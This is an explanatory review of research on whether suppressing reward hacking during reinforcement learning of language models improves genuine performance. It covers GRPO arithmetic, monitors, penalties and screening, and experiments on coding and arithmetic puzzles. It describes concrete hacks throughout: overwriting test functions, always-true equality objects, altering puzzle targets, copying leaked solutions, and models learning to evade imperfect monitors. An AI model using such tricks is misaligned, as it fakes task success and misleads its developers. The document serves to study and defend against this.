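# Whether suppressing reward hacking raises or lowers genuine task performance

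## The question and how genuine performance is measured

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a score called the reward. Training then adjusts the model to favor behavior that raises the reward. Reward hacking occurs when the model earns reward through a flaw in the scoring, without doing the task its developers intended. Developers use reinforcement learning heavily on language models, especially in programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check answers. These checks have flaws, and a model that makes enough attempts will eventually exploit one.

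In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained language models on programming problems and rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed. One problem asked for a sorted list. At step 20 of training, the model correctly used Python's built-in sorting function. By step 40, it instead returned an object whose equality check always comes out true. The test compares the program's output with the expected list, so it passed even though the program had sorted nothing. An exploit is a particular flaw of this kind, or the behavior that uses it.

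Suppose the developers now fix the tests so that the trick fails. The model might get better at programming, since it can earn reward only by solving the problem. It might just as plausibly not improve, because if it used the trick when it could not solve the problem, the fix removes its reward without replacing it. This matters to developers because they have a reason to leave some exploits open if closing them reduces ability.

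### Proxy reward, true reward and verifier

The proxy reward is the score used in training, such as the share of tests passed in the sorting case. The true reward is whether the model did the intended task. It is usually impractical to compute on every attempt, so researchers keep it for evaluation. The verifier determines whether an answer earns reward. It can be a set of tests, a program that compares a final answer with a known solution, or another language model. Training on such automatic checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A wrong answer that the verifier accepts is a false positive.

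*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small environment in which both the proxy reward and the true reward are exact. The model gets a few numbers and a target, and has to write an arithmetic expression that reaches the target and uses each number once. The puzzle and the test are in separate files, and the model can edit both. The proxy reward is 1 if the test file returns "true". The true reward is 1 if the expression reaches the original target with the original numbers. An attempt with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0 is a hack.

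Most tasks are less clear-cut. A program can pass the visible tests and fail hidden ones because of an ordinary bug, and Khalifa and colleagues warn against counting every such case as a hack. Beigi and colleagues count a program as a hack if it scores at least 80% on the proxy tests and under 10% on the complete test suite, and as an honest but narrow solution if it scores between 10% and 80% on the complete suite. The reverse problem is working code that the model did not write. In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained agents on software tasks and caught them copying the reference solution from leftover files. The copied code passes hidden tests too, so someone has to check how the agent got its answer.

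Counting hacks always requires information from outside the training loop. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, proved that whether any accepted answer is wrong cannot be determined from the complete record of a training run, even with every prompt, answer and verdict included. The same verifier could be accepting only correct answers or accepting some wrong ones, and the model would receive the same rewards in both cases. The records would then follow the same distribution, so no method that uses only the record can distinguish the two cases. Hidden tests, a known solution or a human audit can, because each adds information that the verifier lacks.

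*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of when a proxy reward can be hacked. A proxy reward and a true reward form a hackable pair if some change in policy, meaning how the model behaves, would raise the proxy reward and lower the true one. In the paper's example, a robot cleans a house with three rooms that are equally important to the owner. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, it scores higher by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, though the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. If it earns reward for both the attic and the bedroom, a choice with a higher score never leaves the owner with fewer clean rooms.

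This standard is very strict, because once policies may mix actions at random, a proxy is hackable whenever it ranks some policies above others and its ranking differs from the true reward's. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, judged the definition too restrictive and argued for a threshold on the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a version in which a proxy is hackable if fully optimizing it leaves the true reward below that of a reference policy. For a language model, the natural reference policy would be the model before training. This threshold is closer to what a developer cares about, but it doesn't settle whether closing an exploit helps, because a model can finish above its starting point and remain far below what the same training would have achieved with sound tests.

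### Kinds of suppression

Suppression here means any step developers take to reduce hacking. They can repair the environment, as Zhang and colleagues did by removing the leaked solutions and protecting the test files from tampering. They can also change the training signal with a monitor, which flags suspected hacks during training. The developers then either lower a flagged attempt's reward (a penalty) or drop the attempt from the update (screening). A monitor also has false positives, which are honest answers it flags as hacks.

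Developers can also remove any hacks from the worked examples that models often learn from before reinforcement learning starts. Finally, they can change the prompt. In inoculation prompting, for example, developers tell the model during training that the exploit is allowed, then remove that instruction when the model goes into use.

### How GRPO turns rewards into learning

Both expectations about closing an exploit have something to them, and the arithmetic of a common training algorithm shows why. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, comes from Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, and each answer gets a reward. GRPO then computes an advantage for each answer:

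advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out the rewards in the group are. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, with larger changes the further the advantage is from zero.

Suppose a group of eight answers contains two correct answers, two hacks and four failures. If the verifier accepts hacks, four answers get a reward of 1 and four get 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the four accepted answers get an advantage of +1 and the four failures get −1. GRPO therefore reinforces the hacks as strongly as the correct answers. If hacks get a reward of 0 instead, the mean drops to 0.25 and the standard deviation to about 0.43. Each correct answer then gets an advantage of about +1.73, and the other six get about −0.58. GRPO now reinforces each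 correct answer more strongly and no longer reinforces the hacks that compete with them.

The result is different for a harder problem, where the group contains two hacks, six failures and no correct answer. If hacks earn reward, each gets an advantage of +1.73, and the model can learn only to hack. If hacks earn nothing, all eight rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The hopeful expectation therefore fits problems that the model already solves sometimes, while the gloomy one fits problems that it never solves.

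The table also shows the same two groups under two other treatments of hacks. A penalty sets the reward of each hack to −1, and screening removes hacks before averaging.

| Group of eight answers | Treatment of hacks | Correct | Hacked | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 correct, 2 hacked, 4 failed | Reward of 1 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| | Reward of 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| | Reward of −1 | +1.41 | −1.41 | 0 |
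| | Screening | +1.41 | no update | −0.71 |
| 0 correct, 2 hacked, 6 failed | Reward of 1 | none | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| | Reward of 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| | Reward of −1 | none | −1.73 | +0.58 |
| | Screening | none | no update | 0 |

With a reward of −1, all the model learns from the unsolved problem is to prefer a failed honest attempt to a hack. That may keep the exploit from spreading, but it doesn't directly help the model solve the problem.

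The exact figures depend on how the standard deviation is computed, which *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a related training method, lists among the things that affect the estimate. Dividing by seven instead of eight changes +1.73 to +1.62 and −0.58 to −0.54. The paper's formula also includes a small constant that prevents division by zero when all rewards are equal.

More importantly, dividing by the standard deviation produces large advantages in groups where nearly all answers fail or nearly all succeed, because the rewards in those groups have a small spread, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. If one answer in a group of eight is correct and the other seven earn nothing, the correct answer gets an advantage of +2.65. Rare honest successes therefore have a large effect on training once hacks stop earning reward. The same arithmetic makes a monitor's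 mistakes harmful. If a monitor wrongly flags one of two correct answers in a group of eight and cancels its reward, that answer gets −0.38 instead of +1.73, and training makes the model less likely to produce that correct answer again.

Groups in which every answer fails are more common when the tasks are harder. Before training, Zhang and colleagues screened 3,104 usable feature-development tasks, in which an agent adds a complete feature to an existing program. A fast model attempted each task eight times. It never succeeded on about 83% of the tasks, and only 464 had a mixture of successes and failures. In a collection like that, an exploit could earn reward on most of the tasks where honest work earns none.

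### Raw pass rate and genuine performance

The raw pass rate is the share of attempts that the verifier accepts. Every accepted attempt is either a genuine success or a hacked one, which gives a simple identity, with all three terms as shares of all attempts:

raw pass rate = genuine successes + hacked successes

Training uses only the left-hand side. Moya and colleagues make the same split and point out that the expected reward depends only on the total, so the total can rise while its genuine part shrinks. Whether the genuine part shrinks depends on how the hacked share changes during training.

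The identity also means that a falling score is weak evidence of falling ability. Suppose a model trained with an exploit passes 70 of 100 problems, 20 by solving them and 50 by hacking. The developers train it again with the exploit suppressed, and it passes 35, all by solving them. Its score has halved, but it solves 15 more problems than before. If the new score were 20, genuine performance would be unchanged, and if it were 12, genuine performance would have fallen. The raw pass rate drops in all three cases.

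In one early run by Zhang and colleagues, agents recovered leaked solutions in 12.33% of all attempts on the feature tasks, and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned any reward. If every one of those exploits earned reward, about 28.8% of all attempts earned reward, and about 16.5% did so without the exploit. Removing the leaks would then cut the score by more than two fifths, even with no change in the agents' ability. In the runs of Beigi and colleagues, by contrast, the score rose while ability appeared to fall. The proxy pass rate reached 0.86, but the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12.

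Researchers measure genuine performance either by leaving the exploit open during the test and counting hacked successes as failures, or by closing the exploit and counting the solutions that pass. The two methods can give different results because a model tested with the exploit open gets no credit for a problem that it hacked but could have solved.

### Four models to compare

A sound study of suppression needs four versions of the same model, all tested on the same problems:

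- the model before training
- the model trained with the exploit available and nothing done about it
- the model trained with the exploit available and suppression applied
- the exploit-free baseline, meaning the same model trained in the same way in an environment without the exploit

Suppose that, with the exploit closed for the test, the untrained model solves 15% of problems, the model trained with the exploit solves 12%, the one trained with suppression solves 24%, and the exploit-free baseline solves 27%. Comparing each pair of models answers a different question.

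| Pair | Invented result | What the difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| Before training and exploit-free baseline | 15% and 27% | How much the tasks can teach when the scoring is sound |
| Before training and trained with the exploit | 15% and 12% | Whether hacking wore away existing performance, or training still taught something alongside it |
| Trained with the exploit and exploit-free baseline | 12% and 27% | The full cost of the exploit |
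| Trained with the exploit and trained with suppression | 12% and 24% | What suppression gained |
| Before training and trained with suppression | 15% and 24% | Whether the model learned the task or merely stopped hacking |
| Trained with suppression and exploit-free baseline | 24% and 27% | What the remaining hacks and the side effects of suppression cost |

Leaving out one of these models can make a study's results badly misleading. If suppression had only returned the model to the untrained model's score of 15%, a study without the untrained model would report a three-point gain, even though training had produced no improvement. If the exploit-free baseline had also scored 15%, training on these tasks would not have helped even without exploits, so the suppressed model's failure to improve would be little evidence about suppression. When suppression means fixing every exploit before training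 begins, the suppressed model is the exploit-free baseline, so no separate comparison is needed.

According to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a defensible report on reward hacking should state, among other things, the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit, whether the model could inspect the tests or scoring code, and the number of independent runs. It should also state whether the behavior persists once the loophole is closed.

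### Lost ability or habit

In the invented example, the model trained with the exploit scored 12%, three percentage points below its score before training. It may have become worse at programming, or it may be as good as before but still write the exploit out of habit, even though the exploit is closed for the test and earns nothing. A high score on such a test therefore shows that the model has the ability, but a low score is consistent with either explanation.

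More training can help show whether a model that hacks could already do the task. Beigi and colleagues copied a model at about step 180, when it hacked 40% of the time, and continued training the copy on the true reward. Within 20 steps the hack rate fell to 6%, and it later reached 3%, while the share of programs that passed both sets of tests recovered toward 0.49. This looks more like the model dropping a hacking habit than learning a skill from nothing. It isn't conclusive, because training on the true reward also teaches the task, so some of the regained performance may have been new learning. The hacking habit also hadn't vanished, since when the researchers brought back the flawed tests after 80 steps, the model returned to sustained hacking in 22 steps, compared with 164 originally.

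Research on forgetting has the same difficulty. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, taught a model facts about invented people and then trained it only on new facts. Its recall of some of the old facts collapsed, then partly recovered without further training on them. The knowledge must have survived the collapse, so a test at the low point would have wrongly suggested that it was lost. Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, checked for surviving knowledge more directly by briefly retraining a model on half of the data from an earlier task and testing it on the other half. Recovered accuracy stayed near 100% for the first 150 steps of training on a new task and was still 96% at the end.

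Both studies concern recall of facts, and programming skill may behave differently. Researchers could easily adapt the check to programming by giving a hacking model and the untrained model the same short training that doesn't reward hacking, then testing both on new problems. If the hacking model starts with a lower score but improves faster, it probably had the ability all along.

Shao and colleagues sampled many answers to each mathematics problem before and after reinforcement learning. Training made the majority answer more accurate but did not raise the chance that at least one answer was correct. They concluded that the model had become more reliable at producing solutions it could already reach, but had not gained fundamental ability. Suppressing reward hacking could raise genuine performance in the same way, so there is good reason to measure success over many attempts as well as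 over one.

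## Programming problems whose tests the model can overwrite

Two research groups have trained small language models on interview practice problems from LeetCode. In both setups, the model can replace the function that tests its code. Both groups trained models with this exploit available, with it unavailable, and with it available but suppressed. Their results come close to the full comparison of four models, although one group did not report scores from before training.

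Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, used Qwen3-4B, an open model with about four billion parameters. Each prompt states a problem and mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution, but doesn't mention that the model can replace this function by writing its own with the same name. A program that passes earns a reward of 3.0, and correct formatting adds 0.5. With correct formatting, a successful hack therefore earns 3.5, the same as an honest solution, while an honest attempt that fails earns 0.5.

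The researchers counted an answer as a hack only if it passed the model's own tests and failed the real ones. An answer that solved the problem counted as correct even if it also replaced the tests.

The researchers trained on 992 medium and hard problems, excluding any that the model solved in all 16 tries before training. They ran GRPO for 200 steps, using 16 answers to each of 16 problems per step, and repeated each version of the training with three random seeds. To measure genuine performance, they closed the exploit and had each model make ten attempts at each of 113 new problems.

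Before training, Qwen3-4B solved about 20% of the training problems and 12% of the test problems, and it tried to replace the tests in only 0.09% of its answers. With the exploit open, the model was hacking within about 80 to 100 steps in every run. The trained models hacked in 79% of their answers, and in another 14% they solved the problem but replaced the tests anyway. In some runs, these correct answers became rarer late in training while outright hacks became more common. That makes sense, because a model that replaces the tests gets no extra reward for solving the problem.

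### Suppression with perfect labels

The researchers also ran the real tests on every answer, so they could label each hack without error. In one set of runs they gave labeled hacks a penalty of 3.0, and in another they excluded them from the training update. Hacking stayed near 0% with the penalty and at 0.9% with exclusion. When tested with the exploit closed, both sets of models solved more test problems than a baseline trained without the exploit (p < 0.01).

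This last result is odd. A penalty of 3.0 reduces a hack's reward from 3.5 to 0.5, which is what an honest failure earns. With perfect labels, the penalty gives each answer the same reward it would get in an environment without the exploit. Suppression should therefore match the baseline, and it is hard to see why it would do better. One remaining difference is that the baseline's prompt did not mention an evaluation function.

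The result surprised the researchers, who offered two tentative explanations but tested neither. The baseline model might also be writing useless test functions, under names they weren't checking for. Or hacking might go along with poor reasoning in general, so that training against it also improves reasoning.

The gain could also be luck. To calculate significance, the researchers averaged 30 scores for each problem (three seeds times ten attempts) and compared the models problem by problem. This makes it unlikely that the gain came from the choice of test problems, but it is much weaker evidence that three new training runs would show the same gain. The researchers warn that their runs varied a great deal and that a single run would often have misled them.

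Later papers make weaker claims. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026), which uses the same kind of coding environment, describes its best interventions as performing "comparable" to exploit-free training. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, increased the seeds to ten and training to 400 steps. Neither paper repeats the claim of a gain over the baseline, so that gain is best treated as unconfirmed. More plausibly, near-perfect suppression can bring a model up to roughly the level of exploit-free training.

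### What a monitor's mistakes cost

Developers of real systems don't have perfect labels, so *Steering RL Training* also tested less accurate monitors. The researchers simulated some of these by randomly flipping correct labels until the monitor was right 90% or 70% of the time. They also tested a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations) and a judge (a second language model that reads the answer).

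Across runs, the monitor's accuracy correlated with the model's final programming performance, at 0.83 for screening and 0.75 for penalties. Monitor errors probably hurt performance differently under the two methods. When a monitor wrongly screens out an honest answer, the model has less to learn from. A wrong penalty teaches the model to avoid good code, because GRPO gives a single reward to the whole answer.

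At equal accuracy, screening left performance 2.3 percentage points higher than penalties did (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). However, screening ignores hacks instead of discouraging them, and it was worse at stopping them. Hacking rose above 20% in four screening runs and only one penalty run. Screening can also fail abruptly if the monitor flags too much. In one run it removed more than half of all answers, and hacks it had missed came to make up most of the rest. Since correct answers were rare, those hacks had a large effect on each update, and the model soon learned to hack.

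Accuracy was a poor predictor of whether hacking would break out. No hacking occurred when the penalty came from a probe that was right about 80% of the time, but with a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time, hacking broke out in one of three runs. The judge was right only about half the time during training, but it caught roughly 85–95% of the hacks. Its penalty still gave some protection, though the model learned much less programming. Accuracy counts missed hacks and false positives equally, so it doesn't show which kind of error is more common.

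The researchers argued that the model could match the exploit-free baseline even with an imperfect monitor, because it had exceeded that baseline with a perfect one. The argument depends on that gain, which is unconfirmed. If the model only matches the baseline with perfect labels, there is no surplus to offset a monitor's mistakes.

### Ten seeds and longer training

In the 2026 paper, Wong and colleagues used monitors that had less information about the exploit. They trained the main probe on examples of deception and similar behavior from unrelated settings. They gave the judge, a much larger Qwen model, a general description of reward hacking but no hint that the tests could be replaced. They subtracted 3.0 from the reward for each flagged answer.

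Most of these runs hacked anyway. With the exploit closed, the models trained under the judge solved 12.7% of the test problems, slightly more than the untrained model (about 12%). Those trained under the probe did slightly worse than the untrained model. The exploit-free baseline did far better than both. So training on these tasks could improve the model's programming, but with these monitors, 400 steps produced almost no gain.

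Models can learn to evade an imperfect monitor during training, so the monitor's accuracy beforehand is a poor guide to how much protection it will give. Before training, the Qwen judge and another judge, GLM 5.1, were right 85.7% and 85.2% of the time on a labeled set of answers, and each caught about 67% of the hacks. Yet the models trained under GLM 5.1 finished at 19.4%, compared with 12.7% under the Qwen judge. GLM 5.1 was more capable overall, which may explain the difference, but Wong and colleagues caution that they would need to test more judges to be sure.

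The longer runs also showed that screening can fail even with perfect labels. Hacking broke out in four of the ten seeds, although screening had removed every hack from the updates. Answers that replaced the tests but also solved the problem didn't count as hacks, so they stayed in the updates and earned full reward. The model therefore kept learning to replace the tests, and it was never penalized for doing so without a solution. In the 2025 study, the same treatment had held hacking to 0.9%, though the researchers had already noticed it rising slowly. Twice as many steps and more seeds probably made the problem easier to see.

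A penalty half the size of the reward for a correct answer failed to stop the hacking. A penalty twice that size, scaled to the monitor's score, caused 40% of the runs with the probe to collapse into giving only wrong answers. The average penalty was then close to the reward for a correct answer, so most of the training signal came from the monitor instead of the programming problem.

### The same monitors on medical advice and biographies

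Wong and colleagues then tried to apply these lessons to two other tasks. They made the monitors flag more answers, replaced some hard training examples with easier ones, and used either a stronger judge or a probe with screening.

In the first task, the model answers a question from a patient, who suggests a diagnosis that is wrong half the time. The model earns 1.0 for agreeing with a physician's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with the patient's mistake. The improved judge cut this hacking by 23.2 percentage points, to the level of the exploit-free baseline, without lowering performance relative to the unprotected model. The improved probe cut it by 22.4 points but lowered performance by 1.2 points. A model that performs as well as the unprotected one may still perform worse than the exploit-free baseline.

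In the second task, the model writes a short biography of a famous person. The exploit is a scoring mistake that gives double weight to the number of factual claims, so the model can earn more by making facts up. The paper gives the share of claims that Wikipedia supported for all four kinds of model:

| Model | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|
| Before training | 23% |
| Exploit-free baseline | 49% |
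| Trained with the exploit, no protection | 11% |
| Trained with the exploit and the improved judge | 32% |

On this measure, unprotected training made the model less accurate than it was before training. Suppression led to real improvement but left the model well short of the exploit-free baseline. The improved judge almost eliminated the hacking, so the hacks it missed can't explain much of the remaining gap.

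On the paper's combined score for detail, accuracy and quality, the unprotected model scores higher than the one trained with the improved judge, 1.46 to 1.25, because it makes so many claims. A developer who looked only at that score would conclude that suppression had harmed performance.

An earlier version of the paper's abstract claimed that better monitors cut hacking in these two tasks from 70–100% to 0%. The final version claims only that some of these monitors reduced hacking to its level before training. It also concludes that no method fully stopped hacking without affecting performance, a conclusion that fits the programming results better than the medical ones.

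A different approach may suppress hacking with much less loss of genuine performance. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* proposes an extra training term that discourages changes in how the model predicts the words of the prompt, but doesn't restrict changes in its answers. On three tasks, this kept hacking below 3%, compared with up to 100% under ordinary training, and true accuracy stayed the same or improved. The significance of the accuracy result depends on whether the comparison was with an unprotected model or an exploit-free baseline.

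### When honest attempts pay better

Wong and colleagues compare the average rewards for hacking and honest work to explain how even an imperfect monitor can help a model learn to program. Suppose a monitor labels 90% of answers correctly and each flagged answer loses 3.0. A successful hack then earns, on average:

0.5 + 3.0 − 0.9 × 3.0 = 0.8

Around the time hacking broke out, honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time. If the monitor wrongly flags a tenth of them, an honest attempt earns:

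0.5 + 0.35 × 3.0 − 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.25

The paper describes the false positives as correct attempts, but the average is 1.25 only if the monitor flags a tenth of all honest attempts, including failed ones, as random label flipping does. If it mistakenly flagged only correct attempts, the average would be about 1.45. In either case, honest work receives a higher average reward than hacking.

The result depends on the problem's difficulty and the monitor's accuracy. The table extends the same calculation, using a penalty of 3.0 in every column except the last.

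| Attempt | No monitor | 90% accurate | 70% accurate | 90% accurate, penalty of 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack | 3.50 | 0.80 | 1.40 | −0.10 |
| Honest, succeeds 35% of the time | 1.55 | 1.25 | 0.65 | 1.15 |
| Honest, succeeds 20% of the time | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Honest, never succeeds | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.40 | 0.10 |

With the 90% monitor, hacks and honest attempts earn the same average reward when the model solves a problem 20% of the time. The untrained model's average solve rate on the training set was roughly 20%, so hacks would still have earned more reward on harder problems. Because GRPO compares answers to the same problem, training can still reinforce hacks on the hardest problems even when honest attempts earn more reward on average across problems.

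*Steering RL Training* describes a run that failed in a similar way. With a 90% accurate monitor, hacks earned about 0.8 on average, while an honest failure that the monitor did not flag earned 0.5. The researchers suggested raising the penalty to 4.0, which would bring the average hack down to −0.10, but each false positive would then lower an honest answer's reward more.

### Failed hacks, honest attempts and a return to hacking

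If hacking takes over when honest solutions earn too little reward, its spread should depend on how often the model can solve the problems. *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) tested this with two other small models, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. The researchers used LeetCode problems, GRPO and the same rewards of 0.5 and 3.0. They let the models rewrite the test function but did not prompt them to. They chose models from before reinforcement learning with automatic checks became standard, so that any hacking would come from the experiment's training.

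Both models went through three phases across five random seeds. In about the first ten steps, they often rewrote the tests but gained little, because the new tests still checked the answer and their programs failed them. From about step 10 to step 25, they mostly attempted legitimate solutions. These seldom succeeded on medium and hard problems, and after about step 25 the models went back to rewriting the tests. This time they replaced the checks with print statements, so any program would pass.

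In the middle phase, hacking had stopped earning reward and the models tried to solve the task, which looks like the start of what a developer would want. This didn't last because honest attempts earned too little reward as well. Wu and Tang suggest that these attempts may also have helped the models find the better hack, but they offer no direct evidence for this.

To test the role of scarce reward, the researchers limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update. Each step produced 256 answers, and they set the limit at 50, 40, 30, 20 or 10 correct ones. In both models, lower limits shortened the honest phase and made successful hacking take over sooner. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between easy and hard problems, because the problems stayed the same. However, a lower limit also slows the model's progress at programming, so it makes honest reward scarcer later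 in training as well as immediately.

### Scores with the exploit closed

Wu and Tang's best suppression method is a penalty. They wrote pairs of sentences about everyday situations outside programming, one describing an illegitimate shortcut and the other a proper approach. They used the difference in the model's activations on these pairs to calculate a direction associated with shortcuts. During training, they scored each answer along this direction and reduced the reward of those that scored above their group's average.

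The version that worked best multiplies the reward by 1 − α·σ(z), where z is how many standard deviations the answer's score lies above the average, σ is a function that rises from 0.5 to 1 as z increases from zero, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Phi-4-mini still hacked 84.0% of the time when α was 1, but only 24.9% when α was 2. This may be because, as with the 90% accurate monitor, hacking can keep spreading when a penalized hack still gets a higher reward than a failed attempt. For a hack that scores one standard deviation above the average, an α of 1 reduces the reward from 3.5 to about 0.94, which is still more than the 0.5 for an honest failure. An α of 2 reduces it to about −1.6.

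Wu and Tang measured hacking with the exploit available and programming performance with it blocked. The table shows their results as percentages, with α set to 2.

| Model | Hacking, unprotected | Hacking, best suppression | LeetCode, unprotected | LeetCode, best suppression | LeetCode, exploit-free baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9 | 24.9 | 1.2 | 12.0 | 15.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9 | 15.1 | 1.9 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
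| Qwen3-4B | 79.0 | 18.1 | 11.5 | 20.1 | not reported |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.2 | 16.0 | 14.0 | 24.5 | not reported |

Suppression greatly improved performance in all four models compared with leaving the exploit open. It closed about 77% of the gap between the unprotected model and the exploit-free baseline for Phi-4-mini, and about 65% for Llama. Neither model exceeded the baseline, so these results don't support the earlier finding that suppression can outperform exploit-free training. However, Wu and Tang didn't use perfect labels, so this is not a direct test of that finding.

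Wu and Tang also applied each method in an environment without the exploit, which shows how suppression affects performance when there is nothing to suppress. Their best method lowered Phi-4-mini's LeetCode score from 15.2% to 15.0% and left Llama's at 6.8%. A penalty based on a language model judge lowered scores by at most 0.2 points. Phi-4-mini's score fell further with two other methods, to 12.7% when they subtracted a fixed multiple of the shortcut score from the reward and to 12.6% when they removed the shortcut direction from the activations while the model wrote its answers. Wu and Tang attribute these differences to sampling variation. But both methods also lowered Phi-4-mini's score on HumanEval, a set of simpler Python problems, from 68.2% to 65.2%, so a real loss of performance remains possible.

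With the best method, Phi-4-mini finished 3.2 points below its baseline when the exploit was available, and this control helps to explain why. The penalty lowered performance by only 0.2 points when there was no exploit, and the trained model still hacked about a quarter of the time when there was one. Most of the shortfall therefore probably came from the hacking that the penalty failed to prevent.

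Unprotected Phi-4-mini's LeetCode score fell from 15.2% to 1.2%, but the model had not forgotten how to program, since it still scored 57.3% on HumanEval, compared with 68.2% for the exploit-free baseline. It lost over 90% of its LeetCode score but only about 16% of its HumanEval score, which suggests that much of the LeetCode drop came from a habit tied to the kind of problem it had trained on, rather than from lost ability. The comparison doesn't settle the matter, because LeetCode problems are also harder, and a modest loss of ability could lower scores more there.

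Wu and Tang's tables do not include scores from before training, so Phi-4-mini's 12.0% and Llama's 5.1% could reflect either skill gained in training or skill the models already had.

As a rough baseline, untrained Qwen3-4B solved about 12% of the test problems in Wong and colleagues' experiments. In Wu and Tang's experiments, the model scored 11.5% after training without suppression and 20.1% after training with it. If the two sets of problems are similarly hard, training without suppression taught the model almost nothing it could use once the exploit was closed, while training with suppression taught it a good deal. The two teams used different test procedures, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

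### Easier problems

Both teams also tried making it easier to earn reward honestly. Wong and colleagues built three training sets of 992 problems each, on which Qwen3-4B scored 20%, 38% and 49% before training. They tested all the trained models on the same set of problems. Without a monitor, all the runs on the hardest training set ended in hacking, compared with 60% of those on the easiest. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on the easiest set.

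Wu and Tang replaced their medium and hard problems with easy and medium ones. Phi-4-mini kept solving problems honestly and never returned to hacking, but Llama, which solved fewer of them, did. Like the results with limits on correct answers, this suggests that an easier training set helps only if the model can earn enough reward by solving its problems.

Wong and colleagues also measured the effect on genuine performance. Even among runs that ended in hacking, those trained on the easiest set finished about four percentage points higher than those trained on the hardest (p = 0.03). Although the test was harder than the easy training problems, the benefit of additional honest successes outweighed the loss of difficulty.

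To test whether easier problems only delay hacking, Wong and colleagues extended the runs on the easiest set from 400 to 800 steps. Neither hacking nor performance changed significantly, so a delay does not explain why some runs had not learned to hack by step 400.

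## Arithmetic puzzles with editable tests

In the LeetCode experiments, small models discovered the exploit themselves during reinforcement learning. Countdown-Code, a puzzle environment from Khalifa and colleagues, shows that a model can also learn to hack from a few bad examples before reinforcement learning starts. The same researchers compared warnings, penalties, inoculation prompting and cleaned data on one model. Each method held hacking below 20%, but the share of puzzles the model solved ranged from zero to more than three quarters.

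In each puzzle, the model has to reach a target using each given number once, and it can edit both the puzzle file and the test file. It must return both files in full. According to the prompt, the model earns reward only if the test passes.

One puzzle gives the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10 and the target 57. A correct solution is 83 − 96 ÷ 6 − 10. Two of the trained models did not find it and hacked the puzzle instead. Qwen2.5-7B wrote in its reasoning that an exhaustive search had found no solution, then replaced the test with a function that always returns "true" and left the expression blank. Qwen2.5-3B computed 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 = 175 and changed the target to 175.

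Both answers get a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Checking an expression against the original puzzle takes almost no compute, so the researchers could check every answer without using the results in training.

### Reinforcement learning without bad examples

Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight Qwen and Llama models, with three to eight billion parameters, on 4,000 puzzles using GRPO. Only Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack. The other six got better at the puzzles, even though the exploit was available and earned full reward throughout.

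GRPO can only reinforce answers that the model writes, so if a model almost never tries to edit the test, the flaw has little effect on what it learns. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that hacking was also harder than expected to produce with reinforcement learning on about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit. The researchers suspected that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry the behavior from one problem to another. But Wong and colleagues, also using a Qwen 3 model, saw hacking in every unprotected run of their main LeetCode experiment, so the details of the environment clearly matter too.

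### A few hacked examples before reinforcement learning

Developers often begin by fine-tuning a model on solutions written by a stronger one. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. This filter is common, but it can't remove hacks that pass the test. When o4-mini failed to find a solution, it had occasionally rewritten the test instead. About 1.2% of the remaining examples, fewer than 200, were such hacks.

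Fine-tuning on this data left the hacking rate near zero, but reinforcement learning then amplified the behavior in some models. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, which hadn't hacked without the fine-tuning, began to do so within 100 steps and hacked over 96% of the time in the final evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B's hacking rate stayed near zero, and the rates for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%.

The share of hacks in the training data seems to matter more than their number. In a second experiment, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Larger shares made hacking start earlier. Llama-3.2-3B eventually hacked about 80% of the time at all three levels. The 5% set contained only 100 hacks, fewer than were in the larger dataset that had barely affected this model.

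The examples also influenced which exploit the model used. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B nearly always hacked by disabling the test, as o4-mini had. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to hack without any examples, always did it by changing the target.

When hacking rose sharply, true reward stopped rising in some models and fell in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. Khalifa and colleagues describe this as unlearning. Their measurements can't establish that, because the researchers left the exploit available and counted every hacked puzzle as a failure.

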